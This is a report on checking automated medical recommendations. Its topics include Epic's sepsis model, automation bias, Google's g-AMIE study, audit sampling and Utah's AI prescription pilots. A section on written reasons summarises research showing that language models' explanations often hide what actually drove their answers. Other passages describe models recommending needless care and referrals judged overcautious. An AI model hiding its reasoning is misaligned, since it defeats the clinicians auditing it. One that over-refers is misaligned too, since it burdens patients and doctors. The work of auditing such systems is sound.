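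In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. About $26.4 million was a criminal fine and forfeiture, and the rest settled civil claims. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the company had to publish documents about its conduct and let an independent organisation review any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The civil claims covered 13 other sponsored alerts, but those claims remain allegations.

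Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer. Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and public documents reviewed by NPR also indicated that it was Purdue, as WYSO (2020) reported. Purdue pleaded guilty later that year to federal charges that covered the payments.

### Epic's sepsis model

The evidence about Epic's sepsis model concerns error, with no suggestion of payment. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its information sheet gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

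*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), according to a summary by NHLBI, the American heart and lung research institute. The model still raised alerts in 18% of stays, or roughly 6,900, of which about 840 (12%) involved sepsis.

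Most of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The first version also used antibiotics as an input. A model built this way can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating. At Michigan, Epic's model caught only 7% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

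Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a version that hospitals train on their own patients, using a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version in all four. But with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 to 37 across the health systems, so a hospital could not safely copy another's. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

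Even the new accuracy figures depend partly on what doctors did, because the researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics to a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection, that patient can be counted as a correct prediction. The researchers acknowledge that this could inflate the results. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small, but this evidence is limited because the hospitals had already been using the old alerts. Neither validation counted how many patients received unnecessary antibiotics.

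### When reviewers follow wrong advice

Critics of WISeR expected busy reviewers to show automation bias, the tendency to defer to software. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and showed them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

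| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, so radiologists might take more care in practice. They might also take less, because a real product is wrong less often and gives them fewer reasons to doubt it.

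The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more accurate, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than at baseline. The review also reports that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check, and that adding an explanation does not reliably help.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes an earlier randomised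 study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients that compared consultations with and without a chatbot's report. It found no sign that doctors copied the software. An analysis of the doctors' notes could barely distinguish the two groups, and diagnoses, tests ordered and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is the most realistic of these studies, and it counts against the idea that doctors adopt whatever a chatbot writes. But it doesn't establish that they would have rejected a wrong report. If the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have done anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they had checked its reasoning.

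Doctors can also influence the software. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested eight language models, in 21 variants, on 61 published cases. At least three of a model's recommended next steps matched the clinician's in 20.3% of simulations before the model was given the clinician's reasoning, and in 53.8% afterwards. An expert's reasoning improved every variant's diagnoses, but misleading reasoning made those of 14 variants significantly worse. Letting the models do more computation before answering greatly reduced how often they repeated harmful recommendations. A doctor who has already decided to operate and asks a model to confirm the decision may therefore get an answer much less independent than a second opinion.

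### Google's study of physician oversight

Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested a chatbot called g-AMIE that interviews patients but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It summarizes the case and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and plan. A physician must approve the message before the patient sees it.

Actors played patients by text chat in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Experienced doctors then reviewed the summaries and draft messages without knowing who had done each interview. They could edit the draft and send it, or ask for a follow-up consultation.

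| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

The chatbot did better than both human groups, but the results of the doctors' review were less encouraging. The overseeing doctors accepted 56 of g-AMIE's 60 messages, but its leading diagnosis was correct in only 49 cases, so they must have accepted at least seven messages in cases where it was wrong. Some of those messages may still have been safe, if they recommended tests that would have revealed the right diagnosis. Independent physicians judged that the overseeing doctors' edits had made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 21.7% of cases.

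The reviewers did better at correcting invented or missing facts. One g-AMIE summary left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Doctors could find such errors because the full transcript appeared beside the summary, and the researchers report that the doctors consistently corrected them. A contradiction between a summary and a transcript is easier to spot than a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

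The experiment did not test automation bias, because the researchers did not plant errors or tell reviewers which drafts came from software. The human groups also worked in an unfamiliar way, without training. Review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That saving is a large part of the appeal, but it also gives clinics a reason to hurry their reviewers.

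### Too much care or too little

There is little direct evidence on whether current models recommend too much care. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians on whether a patient can manage at home, needs to see a clinician, or needs tests or a referral. Most models were about as accurate as physicians on ordinary cases, but they differed in the errors they made. Several recommended self-care much less often than the physicians did, which would send some people to clinics needlessly. Others did not, so the result doesn't show that language models in general overtreat. It also provides little evidence about surgery or chemotherapy, where an unnecessary recommendation can do far more harm than an unnecessary clinic visit.

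In the g-AMIE study, the system's plans included on average only 38.5% of the next steps that the scenarios called for. This measure has no deduction for unnecessary steps, so a system that ordered every test for every patient would score 100%. The low average therefore does not show that the system avoided recommending unnecessary care.

The overseeing doctors often added tests or more urgent care to the draft plans. Independent physicians did not find the edited plans significantly better, so some of the additions may have been unnecessary. A human reviewer who worries most about missing something can make overtreatment worse.

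### One program compared with one clinician

A surgeon who overtreats harms his own patients. Perwaiz operated at one hospital for 35 years, whereas Practice Fusion's alerts reached 7.5 million patients through 97,000 clinicians in their first five months. If every hospital uses the same faulty program, comparing hospitals with one another won't reveal the fault, just as comparing Neary with Lynch did not. However, software doesn't tire, so it can assess the tenth patient on a Saturday just as it assessed the first.

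A program's decisions are easier to re-examine than a surgeon's, if the hospital has kept the right records. A surgeon can't repeat a decision from 2015 as if unaware of how the patient fared, but an auditor can rerun the program on stored cases, or change one fact, such as how narrow an artery is, and see whether the recommendation changes. The hospitals that adopted Epic's new sepsis model kept the old one running in the background, which let researchers compare the two on the same patients.

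If a supplier updates a program without keeping the old version, an auditor who reruns last year's cases is testing a different program from the one that advised last year's doctors. Epic's current model also differs between hospitals because each trains it on local patients, so a good result at one hospital is only weak evidence about another. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so rerunning a case may not reproduce the original advice.

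If a hospital's log stores only the plan that the doctor approved, nobody can later tell whether the software proposed an unnecessary scan or the doctor added it. The log also needs to include what the doctor typed into the software, since that can influence its recommendation.

An auditor can't detect a false entry from the log alone, even if the log is complete. If a cardiologist overstates how narrow an artery is, the program may recommend a stent every time the auditor reruns the case.

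## Applying clinical checks to automated recommendations

Some checks on clinicians can be applied to software almost unchanged, because someone still has to look at the scan. Others need more adapting, because a supplier can change a program overnight. Researchers have tested some of these checks on software, but the case for the others is inferred from experience with clinicians.

### What carries over

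| Check on clinicians | Equivalent for software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Credentialing | Test each version on local patients before use | Tested: Epic's first sepsis model did much worse at Michigan than its information sheet claimed |
| Second opinion | A clinician decides before seeing the recommendation | Tested, with mixed results |
| Prior authorization | Fixed limits that block certain drugs or patients | Mostly inference |
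| Peer review and clinical audit | Independent clinicians re-read random cases | Tested in Kenyan clinics |
| Outcome monitoring | Track harm separately for each version | Inference |
| Comparing procedure rates | Compare treatment rates with and without the program | One case: Practice Fusion's alerts |
| Complaints and warnings | Patients, nurses and pharmacists can stop a recommendation | Inference |

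Credentialing changes the most when the recommendations come from software. A surgeon's references describe the person who will operate, but a hospital's tests of a program cover only the version tested, so the hospital has to repeat at least part of the testing after each significant update. It should also ask who pays the supplier, since Practice Fusion's customers did not know that a drug company had paid for the alerts. American hospitals have no close equivalent of the National Practitioner Data Bank for software, so a hospital that switches off a faulty program may never warn the next hospital to use it.

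A second opinion can depend on whether the reviewer forms a view before seeing the automated recommendation. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. That independence is useful in an audit, but it is a drawback in everyday care because some of the advice the radiologists resisted was good.

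The best test of re-reading random cases is a Nairobi study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), which compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The raters worked from the clinicians' notes, so an invented or omitted symptom would have misled them.

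Outcome monitoring has the same weakness here, because healthy patients who receive needless treatment will make any harm harder to see in the overall results. A hospital also has to start a new count when the program's version changes, or years of good results from the old version could hide a fault in the new one. To compare treatment rates, a hospital can introduce the program in some clinics before others and see whether rates rise in the clinics that have it.

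### A review procedure

Drogheda and Dublin suggest how a hospital could review a program's recommendations:

1. Somebody independent of both the supplier and the department that uses the program draws cases at random from the full log. The draw includes cases in which the program recommended no treatment.
2. That person collects the scans, test results and other source evidence available on the day, and removes the recommendation and anything that happened afterwards.
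3. A clinician in the right specialty writes down which treatment, if any, the evidence supports, and only then sees what the program recommended.
4. If the two differ, a second clinician judges the case without knowing which opinion came from the software.
5. The same reviewers also judge unlabelled cases in which clinicians treated similar patients without the program.

The reviewers should not get their files from the supplier, because in the Neary case his side chose the files that the Dublin obstetricians read. Hiding the recommendation from the reviewers protects against automation bias. The procedure as a whole is inferred from clinical cases, although researchers have used parts of it on software. In Google's study, for example, the reviewing doctors did not know whether a chatbot or a person had interviewed the patient.

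The comparison with clinicians matters because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they reject the treatment in 12 of 300 software cases (4%) and 15 of 300 clinicians' cases (5%). The program then looks about as good as the doctors, although the hospital might have taken the 12 rejections alone as proof that it was faulty. The result is imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in the software's favour to about 2 against it.

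Some services have little evidence beyond the patient's typed answers. A reviewer who reads the same answers can find a mistake in the program's reasoning, but not a diagnosis the patient forgot to mention. For a share of cases, somebody should therefore telephone the patient or get the laboratory results.

### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose reviewers find no errors in 300 random cases. If 1% of recommendations were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 with no errors would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, by the same sampling formula used for surgeons. The hospital can therefore be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

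If the reviewers miss one error in five, the limit rises to about 1.25%. Even 1% may be a lot, since a program that makes 100,000 recommendations a year could be wrong for almost 1,000 patients.

The result is much weaker evidence about small groups. If ten of the 300 patients had severe kidney disease, the program could be wrong for 26% of such patients and still have a 5% chance of getting all ten right (0.74^10). To bring the limit for them down to 1%, the hospital would need about 300 cases from that group alone. It makes sense to sample extra cases where errors are likely or especially harmful, but to count them separately because, like the flagged files in the Paulus case, they are not representative.

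### Rerunning a case with one fact changed

An auditor can also look for improper influences by running a stored case twice, with one fact changed that should make no difference. For example, the auditor changes a patient's insurance from Medicaid to a generous private plan and keeps the symptoms, history and test results the same. Insurance does not affect whether a headache calls for a brain scan, though it may affect what the patient can afford.

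Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, one changed answer proves little. Suppose the auditor reruns 200 cases with the patient's insurance switched to private, and the recommendation changes in 28 of them. If 14 patients gain a scan and 14 lose one, the changes look random. If 24 gain one and four lose one, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Omar and colleagues (2025) ran a test like this on nine language models in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*. They took 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and wrote each in 32 versions, one with no social background given and 31 that each gave the patient a different one. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients about six to seven times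 as often as physicians considered justified.

When a model recommends a scan for a patient described as rich but not for the same patient described as poor, at least one of the two recommendations is wrong. The comparison doesn't show whether the rich patient is getting an unnecessary scan or the poor one is missing a necessary one, so a clinician has to read the case to decide.

Irrelevant details other than financial ones can also change a model's recommendations. Gourabathina and colleagues added typing errors, stray spaces and anxious or colourful wording to patients' messages in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). The models became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to tell the patient to manage at home, so an audit should look for too little care as well as too much.

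Reruns only find the influences that somebody thinks to test. Changing facts about the patient would not have exposed Practice Fusion's scheme, because the drug company had influenced the rules that triggered the alert, and the same rules applied to every patient. Comparing prescriptions with the alert on and off would have been a better test.

### Why written reasons are not enough

Many programs now give written reasons for their recommendations. A language model can write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in another way, without any intent to deceive. A busy reviewer will be tempted to read only the written reasons, as reviewers did with surgeons' notes.

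*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by giving models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints to questions for newer models that reason at length before answering. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning disclosed its use 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

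METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a more favourable conclusion in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, its reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. If both findings hold in medicine, a model's reasoning is more useful for catching elaborate mistakes than simple biases, such as a preference for well-insured patients, which the model could easily act on without writing it down. None of these experiments used clinical records, and current models may behave differently.

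The reasons are still useful because a reviewer can check the facts they mention. If a program recommends renewing a drug and cites a normal kidney test in March, the reviewer can look up the test. If the result was abnormal, or there was no test, the reviewer has found an error. A normal result confirms the cited fact, but it doesn't show that the program based its recommendation on that fact or that the patient needs the drug.

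### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing several of these checks on patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set aside state rules for a limited trial if the agency that enforces them consents. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a New York company whose software renews prescriptions. Under the terms in *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners. Patients paid $4 per renewal at launch, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

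The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with pharmacy records from the Surescripts network, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It either recommends renewal or sends the case to a physician.

These steps give good evidence that somebody prescribed the drug, but weaker evidence that the patient needs it. Suppose a hospital prescribed a woman a few weeks of omeprazole, a stomach-acid drug on Doctronic's list, after an illness, and nobody told her to stop. Three years later, her label, pharmacy record and answers are genuine, so the software may recommend another 90 days, and a physician who reads the same information may well agree. Her hospital record might show that the original reason had gone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum*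 (2026) shows that in May 2026 the state considered making access to such records a condition of the pilot. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, lists better access to records among the pilot's improvements.

Physicians check every prescription renewal at first and then progressively fewer. In October 2026 Utah approved a bolder trial, in which software from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes similar stages of physician review in that trial.

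| Physician review | Doctronic, original terms | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Soon afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| By monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

The state later tightened Doctronic's first stage. According to the Utah office's FAQ, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before it can move to the next stage, and the office must still approve the move. This is safer than requiring 250 in total, but small samples can still be a problem within a group. If 240 of the 250 prescriptions were for one common drug and ten were for a riskier one, physicians would know very little about how the software handled the riskier drug.

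A monthly percentage is also an odd way to choose a sample size. If the software renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample is 100 cases, which has a 63% chance of including at least one error when 1% of renewals are wrong. If it renews 60, the sample is three cases and the chance falls to about 3%. A fixed minimum number of cases for each group of medicines would make the chance of catching errors more even across groups.

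### The first results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months, while physicians were still checking every case. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious.

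If "overcautious" means that the physician would simply have renewed the drug, 1,000 requests would divide like this:

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Software referred the case | 87 | 193 |

The two sides agree on 848 cases, which gives a kappa of 0.61, well above the 0 expected by chance. The 65 cases matter most because, without a physician's check, the software would have sent those prescriptions to a pharmacy. The prescriptions may still have been necessary, since the missing test might have been normal. In an update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the risk in the disagreements reported by then as "minor-to-moderate" at worst and recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic supplied the analysis of those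 disagreements.

The physicians judged each case from information that the software had gathered, presumably knowing what it had recommended. Both would tend to raise their agreement with the software. According to the state's slides, the reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring if they worked separately and without seeing its recommendation. If they all saw it first, it could have biased them towards the same answer.

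Doctronic had told the state to expect a match rate higher than 91%. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although the leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study, and the visits were not for renewals. Its agreement with the state lists the match rate with physicians as a benchmark but sets no figure for it. Before physicians review less in Utah's newer pilots, which diagnose and treat, the software must always stop when a safety rule applies and must match physicians at least 95% of the time, a threshold Doctronic's 91% would have missed.

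The pilot has not yet shown whether patients benefit. After three months, the state had only anecdotes about convenience and the software's use of several languages, and it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

### Objections and liability

In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and said it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The signatories argued that a renewal is a new clinical decision, in which a doctor checks for side effects and whether the drug still works. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

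The state refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later phases, which were the reason for the pilot. The objections led the state to remove two drugs from the list, butalbital (a sedative used for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats), and the board to set up a working group that now comments on new proposals. In October the state also added outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

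An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance that covers the software. The position of the physician whose name appears on the prescription is less clear. The state's licensing division agreed not to discipline that physician merely for relying on the software, as long as the physician does not deal directly with the patient. The Utah office tells the public that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched", but that overstates their strength, because the state has promised not to enforce them in these cases. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor who also sits on the state's advisory group, said in a medical journal that the contract was murky about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. The state later had the company's terms changed to clarify liability.

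### Compared with a new clinician

One of Utah's ideas for long-term regulation is a "digital residency". A resident is a newly qualified doctor who works under supervision and gradually gains independence. Hospitals also watch an established surgeon's first cases after granting new privileges. Doctronic's stages follow the same logic, and approving one group of medicines at a time resembles granting privileges for specific procedures.

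Supervising software differs from supervising a resident in two ways. A resident's supervisor can examine the patient in person, while Doctronic's reviewers mostly see what the software collected. Software can also change after reviewers have found it competent, in ways that a resident would not. Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a supplier substantially changes a system after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A hospital would not let a surgeon perform heart surgery on the strength of a supervised year of hernia repairs, and software should likewise return to the first stage of supervision after a major update. This recommendation is an inference from medical training, as nobody has tested whether staged supervision of software prevents harm.

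### Who monitors, who suspends and who finds the patients

American federal law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently instead of mainly relying on them. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its reading of the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules just because a program offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. More programs can therefore reach hospitals without FDA review. Hospitals that rely on the programs' written reasons face the problem that Turpin and colleagues found, which is that a language model's explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

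The exemption covers software for clinicians, so it does not obviously fit a service like Doctronic's, which deals with patients directly. But the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

That leaves most of the monitoring to hospitals. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals put named people in charge of AI, check a program's performance locally, keep monitoring it and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them.

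The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign trained people to oversee it and to monitor how it works. If the hospital has reason to think the system endangers patients, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

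In Utah, Doctronic must report to the state every month, and state law requires a state office to audit the pilot. Either the state or the company can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. But the company must report only harm it "becomes aware" of, and it may not find out about a bad reaction if the patient goes to a hospital unfamiliar with Doctronic. The acne pilot is stricter. A report of any severe reaction or critical system failure must reach regulators within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything.

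None of these arrangements deals adequately with finding affected patients. Doctronic's reporting duties do not require it to search for everyone who received a faulty renewal. EU law requires hospitals to keep the system's logs for at least six months, which is far too short for a problem like Paterson's, which took more than a decade to emerge. The organisation that treats the patients is best placed to trace them, because it has their addresses and records. If its log shows which version of the program was used for each patient, listing everyone who received advice from a faulty version could take only an afternoon. The hospital should also name somebody who can switch the program off without asking the supplier or the department that bought it.

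### Whether review cancels the benefit

One objection to these checks is that software saves nothing if a doctor has to repeat its work. Delay also harms patients, such as those who run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for a signature. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He was arguing for his company's own product, and difficulty with renewals explains only part of the problem.

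Sampling makes checking much easier when the numbers are large. If a service handles 10,000 renewals a month and doctors spend four minutes on each, doing them all by hand takes 667 hours. If software drafts them and a doctor spends two minutes checking each, the work takes 333 hours, and the doctor will probably be skimming by the end of the day. If reviewers instead spend ten minutes on each of 300 random cases, with the test results in front of them, they need 50 hours. They will learn more about the software's error rate than the doctor who skimmed every draft, but they will not stop an individual mistake before it reaches the patient.

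A clinic with 400 renewals a month gains little from carefully reviewing 300 of them, because the reviews would take longer than doing the renewals. It would have to pool its cases with other clinics that use the same version of the recommendation system, or spread the review over a year and accept a later warning.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on how much harm an error could do. Utah's office says it is less willing to test software whose errors would do more harm and be harder to undo. A needless acne cream may cause redness and peeling, but the patient can stop using it. If software recommends a mastectomy or chemotherapy, a pathologist may need half an hour to reread the slides before treatment begins, but that time is trivial compared with the harm of unnecessary treatment.
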